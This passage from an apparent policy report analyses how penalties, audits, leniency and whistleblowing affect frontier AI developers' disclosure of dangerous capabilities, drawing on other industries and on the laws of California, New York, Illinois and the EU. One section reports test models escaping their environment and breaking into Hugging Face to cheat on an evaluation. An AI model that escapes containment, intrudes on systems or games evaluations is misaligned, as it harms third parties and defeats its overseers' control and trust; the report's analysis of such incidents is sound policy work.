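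Participants in the laboratory experiments had something at stake, but not much. Friesen and Gangadharan's participants gained $4.50 on average by hiding an accident, while a developer might avoid weeks of delay by hiding a capability. The two economists draw on a theory that people resist temptation until the reward outweighs their wish to see themselves as honest. In a company, different people may run a test, write the report and approve it, so none of them need feel that they lied. Requiring a named executive to sign each report might preserve some of the effect of compulsory reporting, but the experiments didn't test this.

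The Gujarat trial is more relevant because it involved real businesses and a regulator that could close them. But it covered 473 plants, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Suppose a regulator tried a new audit system on five of ten developers. Even if none of those five concealed a capability and three of the other five did, chance alone would produce a result this favourable to the new system about 8% of the time. The regulator would also first have to find out which developers were concealing something.

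Random assignment of auditors would also be harder with AI developers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and checking a plant took about a day per visit. An evaluator needs much longer to learn how a developer's models and tools work. For audits that need this much initial work, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time, but that would give the auditor and the developer longer to become friendly.

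The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is in what is measured. In Gujarat, auditors and rechecking teams used the same standard methods, usually within a couple of weeks of each other, so a large and consistent gap between their readings was evidence of false reporting. But two honest evaluators of an AI model can reach different conclusions because one has better prompts or tools. Paying evaluators to agree with a recheck could even encourage them to run only the standard tests, because anyone who looked harder and found more would appear inaccurate. A regulator could avoid this by basing the bonus on test models whose dangerous capabilities it knows but has not revealed to the evaluators.

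## What disclosure programmes in other industries achieved

In most of the experiments, the researchers could find out what participants were hiding, but nobody can do this for companies in a real disclosure programme. An agency has records only of the violations that companies reported or inspectors found. These records are still worth studying because they cover real companies that faced real penalties, often over decades.

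### Violations that nobody sees

Suppose an agency introduces leniency for self-reporting, and companies then report 30 violations a year instead of 20. If they commit 50 violations a year throughout, the share they report has risen from 40% to 60%, and the number they hide has fallen from 30 to 20. But leniency may instead have made them less careful. If they now commit 75 violations and still report 40%, they hide 45. The agency receives 30 reports in both cases, so it can't tell from the number of reports whether its programme is working.

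Companies also choose whether to report, which creates a selection problem. Better-run companies may be more likely to come forward, so they could have cleaner records afterwards even if the programme had no effect. No study of these programmes removes this problem completely, but some reduce it by measuring outcomes that can be observed whether or not a company reports, and others by using rule changes that the companies didn't choose.

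### Two schedules of penalty reductions

The US Environmental Protection Agency launched its Audit Policy in 1995 to encourage companies to look for their own violations and report them. Under the 2000 version, EPA waives the whole "gravity-based" penalty, the part that reflects how serious the violation was, if a company meets nine conditions. It can still collect the part that recovers what the company gained by breaking the law.

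*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) sets out the EPA's conditions. The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system, not through monitoring the law already requires. It must tell the EPA in writing within 21 days, and before the agency or a third party would probably have found the problem. It usually has 60 days to correct the violation, and must also cooperate and take steps to prevent a recurrence. Repeat violations don't qualify, nor do those that caused serious harm, may have posed an imminent danger or broke the terms of an order.

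A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery gets a 75% reduction. The EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution.

In March 2026, the US Justice Department introduced its first department-wide policy for companies that report their own crimes. A company that reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and puts things right avoids prosecution, fines and an outside monitor unless there are aggravating circumstances, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy all criminal cases*. It still has to give up its gains from the misconduct and compensate victims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) explains.

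Under the US Department of Justice's corporate enforcement policy, a self-report that falls just short of the requirements is called a "near miss". McDermott's *DOJ further incentivizes corporate self-disclosures in first uniform policy* says this usually happens because the department already knew about the misconduct, the company already had a duty to disclose it, or the company waited too long. The company then gets a non-prosecution agreement and a fine 50–75% below the low end of the sentencing range, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOJ Announces First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. In all other cases, prosecutors decide the outcome.

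The table applies both schedules to a company that gained 60 by breaking the law. If the enforcer catches it, the company loses that gain and pays a penalty of 340, for a total of 400. The last column shows how high the chance of getting caught must be before reporting costs less than staying silent. The figures leave out the costs of repairs, lawsuits and lost customers.

| Outcome | Reduction in the penalty | Cost of reporting | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of getting caught exceeds |
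|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, all nine conditions met | 100% | 60 | 15% |
| EPA, all except systematic discovery | 75% | 145 | 36% |
| Justice Department, full credit | 100% | 60 | 15% |
| Justice Department, near miss | 50–75% | 145–230 | 36–58% |

Under the Audit Policy, a company in this example saves 85 if it found the violation through a systematic search. The theory predicts that the risk of producing evidence against itself will discourage a company from self-auditing, and the saving helps to offset that risk.

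Neither schedule would transfer easily to AI. Both give full credit only for voluntary reports, so if a law required developers to test their models and report the results, an honest report might not qualify. The EPA's exclusion of serious dangers would also deny credit to the reports an AI regulator most wants.

The EPA has rarely used that exclusion. According to the trade publication EHS Daily Advisor, the agency disclosed that nearly 28,000 facilities had reported violations between 1995 and 2020, and that it had refused relief on grounds of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. One of those cases involved an employee's death. The agency may have been generous, or companies with very serious violations may not have come forward.

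### Who reports, and what they do next

Companies seem to report their own violations mostly when they expect to get caught. In *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2007) summarise their earlier research, which found that facilities self-reported more if inspectors had recently visited them, if they had faced an enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. The agency sometimes made the threat explicit, as when it wrote to tell small steel mills that they had a chance to comply before it and the states began "increased inspections".

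This fits the models, in which leniency encourages disclosure only if firms that stay silent risk being caught. But agencies tend to inspect the facilities they suspect, and those facilities may report more because they have more violations. Not every study of the policy has found a link between inspections and self-reporting. If the link is real, a regulator can't use self-reporting as a cheaper replacement for inspections, because inspections prompt the reports.

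The reported violations range from paperwork failures, such as mislabelled hazardous materials, to missing pollution controls and illegal shipments of waste. They concern reporting rules more often, and emissions less often, than the violations inspectors find. Toffel and Short cite Pfaff and Sanchirico's suggestion that companies don't disclose significant violations because the policy offers them a bad deal. An AI regulator with a similar programme might receive many reports of late filings and few of dangerous capabilities.

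Counting the violations that inspectors find can be misleading as a test of whether companies behave better after reporting, because if inspectors visit these companies less often, they will find fewer violations even if nothing has improved. In their 2008 version, Toffel and Short instead looked at accidental releases of toxic chemicals, for example from ruptured or overfilled tanks. These don't depend on an inspector's visit, although the facilities report them themselves.

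On average, facilities that had disclosed a violation and committed to policing themselves later had fewer such releases, and regulators inspected them less. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records, but there was no evidence of either among those with a history of problems. The published article, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had reported. Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was warranted because these companies improved their compliance and environmental performance.

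Regulators had not promised this treatment, and EPA staff disagreed about how to interpret a disclosure. One inspector told Toffel and Short that she would be less suspicious of a company that reported a violation. Another said he would be more suspicious, since a facility that makes one mistake probably makes others.

The 2008 paper explains the results with signalling theory. A signal is informative only if it is too burdensome for bad companies to imitate. Many voluntary environmental programmes require little more than a registration form, and a review of them cited in the paper found that participants performed no better than non-participants. A company that uses the Audit Policy has to run an internal auditing system and admit to breaking the law. Even so, disclosure predicted good behaviour only for companies that already had a good record. Frontier AI developers have little track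 record of this kind, so a regulator would struggle to decide which of them had earned fewer audits.

Many disclosure programmes have had even less scrutiny. The US aviation regulator launched its safety reporting programme in 1975 but had no formal national evaluation of whether the programme worked, according to a 2004 government review quoted by Toffel and Short.

### The race to confess

The Justice Department's schedule doesn't apply to cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up markets. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the schedule leaves antitrust to a separate programme. That programme gives leniency only to the first company to confess.

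In an example with two companies, if both keep quiet, each earns another 100 from the cartel and has a 10% chance of paying a penalty of 400, so silence is worth 60 on average. If one confesses, the cartel ends, the company that confessed pays nothing, and the other pays 400. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects to pay 200.

Let q be one company's estimate of the chance that the other will confess. Silence is worth 60 − 460q on average and confessing is worth −200q, so the company does better to confess once q exceeds about 23%. Suppose the enforcer instead halved the penalty for every company that confessed. If both companies confessed, they would still pay 200 each, but a company would now keep quiet until q reached about 57%. When only the first to confess is rewarded, a small amount of distrust is enough to break up the cartel. Landeo and Spier's model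 of ordered leniency relies on the same kind of race to confess first.

Researchers can't easily measure whether leniency for cartels works, because they can count only the cartels that authorities discover. Fewer discoveries could mean that there are fewer cartels or that they hide better. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, used the timing of discoveries to distinguish the two. He studied a 1993 US reform that made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began.

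Suppose there are 100 cartels, and each year the authorities discover 10% of them and 10 new ones form. If the reform only improved detection, discoveries would jump and then fall back to 10 a year, because in the long run the authorities can't discover more cartels than form. If it only deterred new cartels, discoveries would decline without a jump. Discoveries actually rose around the time of the reform and then fell below their earlier level, which suggests the reform did both.

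Miller estimated that leniency reduced cartel formation by 59% and raised the detection rate by 62%. In the example, annual discoveries would rise from 10 to about 16 and eventually settle at about 4. These estimates depend on his model of how cartels behave, and other enforcement changes around 1993 could have distorted them.

A developer that conceals a capability on its own has no fellow offender who might report it first. But its employees may know about the capability, and a company that expects one of them to talk has a reason to report quickly. Under the Justice Department's schedule, the company in the earlier example would pay 60 if it reported first. If an employee had already told the department, the company would pay between 145 and 230. According to Arnall Golden Gregory, the policy's timing rules for whistleblower cases make it more important for companies to investigate and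 decide quickly.

### Employees who report their employers

In the terms of the economic models, whistleblowers raise the chance that an enforcer detects concealment. In the running example, the regulator has to audit 25% of silent developers to deter concealment. Let w be the chance that a tip exposes a concealing developer. If audits always find the capability, the developer's total chance of getting caught is

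1 − (1 − p)(1 − w),

where p is the audit rate.

Suppose 20 employees know about the capability, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. Then w, the chance that at least one of them exposes it, is about 18%, and the regulator needs to audit only about 8% of silent developers. If fear of retaliation halves each employee's chance, the required audit rate rises to 17%. If instead each employee's chance stays at 1% but the developer lets only five people see the results, the rate rises to 21%. In practice, employees' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because colleagues share managers and loyalties.

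In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what moves people to report and what happens to them. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each case, they collected details of the whistleblower, the organisation and the wrongdoing from interviews, news reports and academic work.

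The whistleblowers in these cases are all fairly famous and all succeeded in exposing something, so the sample can't show how often people stay silent or how often a tip fails. Beri and Baker partly made up for this by looking at colleagues who knew and didn't report, and by treating each case as a series of attempts, many of which failed. They also compared their results with studies that didn't select famous cases. One, a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers, also found that moral motives were important.

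Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the 30 whistleblowers (at least 17, with three cases unclear). Between 20% and 30% lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%. The true rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers could be lower, since a dramatic conflict makes a case more newsworthy. But the sample may also be missing people who never spoke up because they expected severe retaliation.

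At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and most of these were mid-level employees or executives. Half first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually told someone outside it. A developer that handles internal complaints badly therefore gives its employees a reason to go to the regulator.

The timing is less encouraging for AI. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first spoke up within a year of discovering the problem, which is quick for a fraud that has lasted several years. But OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it. A tip that arrives after a year might help punish a developer, but it would probably come too late to keep a dangerous model from being used.

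Moral concerns played a part in at least 87% of the whistleblowing cases, and money in only 27%. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that rewards are ineffective. A review of experiments cited by Beri and Baker found that rewards make people more likely to report, although the evidence on whether money weakens moral motives is mixed.

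Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the sanction. Two US financial regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, pay 10–30%. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, where employees may be giving up very lucrative careers, unless the sanctions are large enough for a smaller share to compensate them. The reward should be smaller than the sanction, because otherwise a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

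When an employee's reward for a tip is a percentage of the sanction, a small sanction means a small reward. Suppose an employee sees a 60% chance of losing $2 million in future pay and a 50% chance that the tip will succeed. The expected loss is $1.2 million, so the reward for a successful tip has to be at least $2.4 million. If the reward is 30% of the sanction, the sanction has to be at least $8 million, and if it is 10%, at least $24 million. If the law capped the sanction at $1 million, the reward would be at most $300,000 even at the 30% rate. A low maximum sanction therefore weakens tips as well as audits.

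Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many succeed. If false tips often led to penalties, companies would expect penalties whether or not they complied, and would have less reason to comply. A whistleblower office therefore needs enough skilled staff to sort the tips. Critics cited by Beri and Baker say the SEC's office has struggled to do this because only 30–50 people handle its tips.

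Their other proposals would make speaking up less risky. They include a ban on retaliation (some AI laws already have whistleblower clauses), anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and witness protection for people who receive threats of violence. Another is an advice service that would tell employees whether they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This could be especially useful at an AI company, where an employee may know that a test was weak but not whether it was weak enough to break a rule.

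### When regulators published six million hidden reports

Competitors may learn from a problem no matter who reveals it. In Ding's model, a public warning can lead rivals to speed up, but the best evidence from another industry on how competitors respond to bad news suggests the opposite.

In the United States, makers of medical devices must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions, and most of these reports go into a public database. But from 1999, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some manufacturers file quarterly summaries that it didn't publish. The programme began with a dozen types of product, such as breast implants and heart valves, and eventually covered 102. Few outsiders knew about it, and even a former FDA deputy commissioner was unaware of it. After a news investigation in March 2019, the agency closed the programme and released 6 million reports.

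*Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17%. An earlier draft of the paper (Cunningham and Kao, 2025) put the fall at 19% and gives more detail on the method. In that draft, Cunningham and Kao counted applications to sell new devices, comparing markets that had reports in the hidden database with markets that had none, before and after 2019.

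This design avoids much of the selection problem, because the FDA released every company's reports at once and no company chose to disclose. The affected markets had more new devices to begin with, but the gap between them and the other markets had not changed significantly before 2019. The result also held when Cunningham and Kao left out products that Covid-19 had affected.

The release could have discouraged innovation because companies could no longer hide faults in their own devices, or because they learned about faults in other companies' devices. The FDA began to withdraw permission for hidden reports in 2017 and published the old ones in 2019, which helps to separate the two effects. Applications fell somewhat after 2017, especially among companies with hidden reports, but fell significantly more after 2019. Kao and Cunningham conclude that companies were reacting mainly to what they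 learned about their competitors' products.

New devices also became safer and higher in quality. The 2025 draft describes devices from companies entering these markets as more novel, but the 2026 version describes new devices as more incremental.

These results don't contradict Ding, because the reports were about product hazards rather than competitors' technical breakthroughs. Companies learned from them that a type of product was riskier than they had thought, and probably less profitable. The device study therefore supports Ding's assumption that evidence of a hazard slows rivals down, but doesn't test whether news of another lab's lead speeds them up.

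Rivals' reactions may therefore depend on whether a report describes a fault or an achievement. Competitors who read that an AI system leaks customers' data learn of a risk they may share, and they might respond as the device makers did. If they read instead that a model can break into well-protected computers, they learn what their own next model could do. Some customers would pay for that ability, which gives competitors a reason to want it, whereas device makers had no such reason to want the faults they read about.

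The fall in innovation was smaller in markets without close substitutes. Frontier models compete closely, so bad news about one could have a relatively large effect on the others. But the FDA released two decades of reports covering whole markets, and rivals would learn much less from a single warning by one AI developer.

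## What AI laws and proposals set as penalties, audits and leniency

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to disclose what they know about the dangers of their models, and the European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. Each law sets a maximum penalty and authorizes someone to check reports, and some also offer concessions to companies that cooperate. These provisions supply values for the economic models.

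### Four laws compared

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

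New York and Illinois copied much of this wording. The version of New York's RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file ownership and contact details from January 2027, and to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors from January 2028. Of the three state laws, only California's was fully in force in December 2026.

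The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a detailed way to meet those duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must report about capabilities | Its danger thresholds; a summary of risk assessments at each release; regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | That a model has reached the Act's computing threshold; under the code, a report on the model's risks by the time of release |
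| To whom | The public; for internal use, the Office of Emergency Services in confidence | The public; for internal use, an office in the Department of Financial Services in confidence | The public; for internal use, the state emergency agency in confidence | The Commission's AI Office |
| Who may check | The Attorney General, by investigating and suing | The Attorney General, by investigating and suing | An auditor that the developer hires each year, and the Attorney General | The Commission, which can demand documents and test the model |
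| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| False statements | Illegal if material, unless reasonable and made in good faith | The same | The same | The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests |
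| Credit for disclosure or cooperation | None specified | None specified | None specified | The Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | Not fully | Yes |

None of the three states sets a danger threshold or prescribes a test. The law requires a large developer to write its own framework and follow it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The release report summarises only the assessments that the framework called for, so a developer with an undemanding framework can comply by reporting the results of weak tests. The EU Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave.

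The exemption for honest mistakes covers a false statement only if it was reasonable as well as sincere, so a developer that ran a weak test and then confidently announced that its model was safe might still be liable. An enforcer could use this requirement against under-elicitation if it found out how weak the test was.

Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less also must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty sections in all three states name only large developers, so these laws effectively set no penalty for smaller ones.

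### Who checks

SB 53 does not assign any agency to inspect models or developers' test records. The Attorney General can investigate a suspected violation, but first needs a reason to suspect one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

Whistleblowers may give regulators reason to suspect a developer. Two of the three states' laws protect some whistleblowers through rules on confidentiality and retaliation, while New York's leaves the matter to other laws. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The legislature dropped contractors from these protections, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. None of the three laws provides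 payment for tips.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. In the models' terms, the audit probability rises to 100%. But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with its framework and published what the law requires, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun capability tests. If such an audit exposed a concealed capability half the time, the expected penalty for a first violation would be $500,000.

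The Illinois auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but they leave out the random assignment, central payment and surprise rechecks that the Gujarat trial combined. A developer could also skip the audit. The maximum penalty for that is the same as for any other violation, so the fine alone won't stop a developer that could lose more than $1 million from an auditor's findings.

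New York requires no audit, but it charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, which gives the responsible office funding that doesn't depend on how many violations it finds. Illinois charges a similar fee.

### How long a delay each penalty can outweigh

Honest reporting can be in a developer's financial interest only if it costs no more than the audit probability times the maximum penalty. If concealment were always detected, a $1 million penalty could outweigh a reporting cost of up to $1 million. If 25% of developers are audited, the limit is $250,000.

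Nobody has published a figure for what a delayed release costs a frontier developer, so this comparison assumes that each day of delay costs 10% of the company's daily revenue, because it can't yet sell the new model and loses some customers to rivals. A developer with yearly revenue of $500 million would lose about $137,000 per day of delay, and one with revenue of $20 billion would lose about $5.5 million.

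| Maximum penalty | Largest reporting cost, certain audit | Largest reporting cost, 25% audits | Delay it outweighs at a $500 million developer (certain / 25%) | Delay it outweighs at a $20 billion developer (certain / 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; first violation elsewhere) | $1 million | $250,000 | 7 days / 2 days | 4 hours / 1 hour |
| $3 million (later violations in New York and Illinois) | $3 million | $750,000 | 22 days / 5 days | 13 hours / 3 hours |
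| 3% of turnover (EU) | 3% of turnover | 0.75% of turnover | 110 days / 27 days | 110 days / 27 days |

OpenAI released Astra roughly four weeks after its first warning. At the assumed rate, a delay of that length would cost the smaller developer $3.8 million and the larger one $153 million. California's maximum penalty is less than either cost, even with perfect detection. The EU's maximum exceeds both costs if discovery is certain, but falls just short with audits at 25%. It works equally well at both companies because it grows with turnover, at 3% of annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth.

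The assumption that a day's delay costs 10% of daily revenue could easily be wrong. If it cost only 1%, California's penalty would exceed the cost of 73 days' delay at the smaller company but still less than two days' at the larger. If it cost 50%, the EU's fine would exceed the cost of 22 days' delay if an audit were certain, and of five or six days' if the chance of an audit were 25%. The table also leaves out the cost of safeguards, which can be a large part of the cost of reporting. The finding about California and the biggest developers is therefore fairly reliable, but whether the EU's fine is large enough depends on figures that only the developers have.

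One concealed capability could also lead to several violations. Suppose a developer publishes a false summary at release, files two false summaries of internal risk and breaks its own framework. California could fine it up to $4 million. If New York and Illinois each counted one first violation and three later ones, each could seek up to $10 million. The total of $24 million would still be less than the $20 billion developer would lose from a five-day delay.

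Legislators considered much heavier penalties. California legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the analysis for the State Assembly. New York originally set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that SB 1047's penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The expected penalty for a later violation would exceed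 the cost of a $153 million delay if the chance of getting caught was above 51%.

### Losses beyond the fine

A large company caught concealing a capability may lose more in sales than it pays in fines, because the EU can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. For example, a developer that earns 20% of its revenue in the EU and is shut out of that market for six months would lose 10% of a year's revenue, over three times the maximum fine.

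Damage to reputation could be even greater. If a company worth $500 billion lost 1% of its value when its concealment became public, its shareholders would lose $5 billion. A 4% chance of that loss would outweigh the $153 million cost of the delay. But part of the loss might have followed an honest report too, and only the additional loss from concealment deters it. Caution doesn't necessarily lower a company's share price, as the jump in Anthropic's shares after news of its delay suggests.

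Private lawsuits are a limited threat to developers. New York and Illinois rule out private suits for violations of their AI laws, and in California only the Attorney General can recover the penalty. All three states' AI laws leave other laws in place, so someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary liability law. That person would have to show that the developer was responsible, and New York's law expressly preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was.

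Investors can sue a company under US securities law if a material falsehood misled them. An AI developer is most exposed to such suits if it makes a false report about a capability. It is less exposed if it stays silent, because the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that a pure omission does not breach the part of the main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. It is even less exposed if it never tested for the capability, because investors suing under that rule must usually show that the company knew the truth or was reckless. Securities law therefore increases the penalty for lying but, like other penalties for knowing concealment, also gives developers a reason not to test.

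### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. California's AI safety law had been in force for over six months, but the state considered the intrusion to be below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

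SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
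- deception by a model against its own developer, to get around controls or monitoring, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require injury or property damage. The fourth comes closest to what happened, but it covers only deception of the developer that reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. Breaking into another company is not on the list. Legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm, so the law does not cover near misses, which are often the only warning before a disaster.

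OpenAI disclosed the intrusion anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. These disclosures are some evidence that developers will report even when they have no duty to. But the victim of a break-in may notice it and go public. A developer that finds a dangerous capability in a sealed test has less reason to expect the news to come out, because the test has no victim.

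SB 53 does not count a capability as an incident. A developer has to publish its risk assessments only when it releases the model. Before then, it sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The whole period from OpenAI's first warning about Astra to the model's release could have fallen between two quarterly summaries. New York and Illinois also default to three months, but they allow a different schedule only if the agency agrees.

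Both states also use the same four categories of incident as California, but they give developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline doesn't apply to events outside those categories. New York could fix this without a new statute, since its law lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, meaning "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

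This would cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, but not a model that shows the same ability in a test without escaping. Neither change would raise the $1 million maximum penalty.

OpenAI may also gain from the request. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who argued that such rules could act as a "moat" around established developers because newer companies would struggle to pay for the staff and monitoring. If monitoring cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 10% for one with $500 million. Kimura added that the protections might still be necessary.

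California's attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill for stronger guardrails and "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026). If a speed limit slowed every developer equally, a developer that reported a dangerous capability would lose fewer customers to rivals during the resulting delay, so honest reporting would cost it less.

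### Licensed private verifiers

Several proposals would have private organisations do the checking that state agencies don't. Governments would set safety outcomes and license independent verification organisations, which would compete to certify developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's "regulatory markets" and Dean Ball's "private governance". Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators or agencies do, and can update their standards as it changes.

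The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. The verifiers would audit the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations.

California followed on 9 September, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and, from that date, bars unregistered people from carrying out audits under state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards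 were still developing.

Both laws define an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That could include how a developer tests its models, but it does not require independent testing of them.

The essay's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, so a strict verifier might lose its client to a more lenient one. Licensing can offset this if the verifier has enough to lose. Suppose each client is worth $5 million in future profits, and a verifier that reports a serious violation loses that client. If it covers up the violation, the state has a 25% chance of finding out and revoking its licence. With four clients, the licence is worth $20 million, so the expected loss from a cover-up is also $5 million. With fewer than four, covering up is more profitable than reporting.

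This is awkward for frontier AI, where the verifiers would share only a handful of clients. More competition would leave each verifier with fewer clients and a less valuable licence. The calculation also assumes that the state rechecks a quarter of the verifiers' work, which requires the state to have the expertise that licensing was supposed to make unnecessary.

The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that overlooks a danger may have to pay for the harm, so it has a financial reason to assess developers carefully. A developer could still shop around, but a careless insurer would lose money by offering it a cheap policy. Insurance works less well for the worst dangers. If a catastrophe could cost more than an insurer can pay, the insurer would ignore part of the risk, as a judgment-proof developer would. Insurers also need ways to detect concealed capabilities,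 because higher premiums for dangerous models give developers another reason to hide what their models can do.

### The case for leniency, and against it

Some proposals would reward developers for submitting to outside checks. An earlier version of SB 813 would have shielded them from tort liability (lawsuits for harm) if they met an accredited organisation's standards. Xinhua's account of the law that Newsom signed includes no such shield. In Connecticut, certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a safe harbour conditional on the developer's conduct.

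In an August 2025 letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI asked Newsom to recognise federal and international frameworks as a way to comply with state law. SB 53 partly does this by letting California accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own. This saves developers duplicate paperwork, but it isn't leniency, since a developer that breaks the federal rules also breaks the state law.

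The best argument for substantial leniency concerns developers that have already missed a report. Suppose a developer has concealed a capability in breach of EU rules and has a 25% chance of getting caught. If it stays silent, its expected fine is 0.75% of yearly revenue. If it confesses, it faces a four-week delay, which costs 0.77% on the earlier assumption, plus a fine of up to 3%. Confessing therefore costs 3.77% with the full fine and 2.27% with half of it, both far more than silence. The two options cost about the same only if the Commission forgives the whole fine, and a 26% chance of discovery would then make confession the better choice. A developer that confessed would add safeguards to the model while they could still help.

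Leniency can achieve very little under the state laws. For the $20 billion developer, waiving California's full $1 million penalty would reduce the cost of coming forward by less than 1%. A state that wanted to use leniency would first have to set a penalty large enough for waiving it to matter.

However, a promise to forgive late reports weakens the incentive to report on time. A developer could conceal a capability, sell the model for two months without safeguards, and report the capability when an audit seemed likely. The regulator can reduce this problem by requiring the report to come before any investigation and by taking away the profit from the delay, as the EPA's policy does with gains from pollution, but neither measure undoes harm the model caused in the meantime.

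A shield from lawsuits is a more serious problem, because liability may be a much larger penalty than any fine. Suppose a dangerous model has a 2% chance of leading to a $500 million judgment unless its developer spends $4 million on safeguards. The expected judgment is $10 million, so the developer pays for the safeguards. If certification removed the liability regardless of what the developer had told its auditor, the developer could hide the capability and save the $4 million. Any victims would also lose their compensation.

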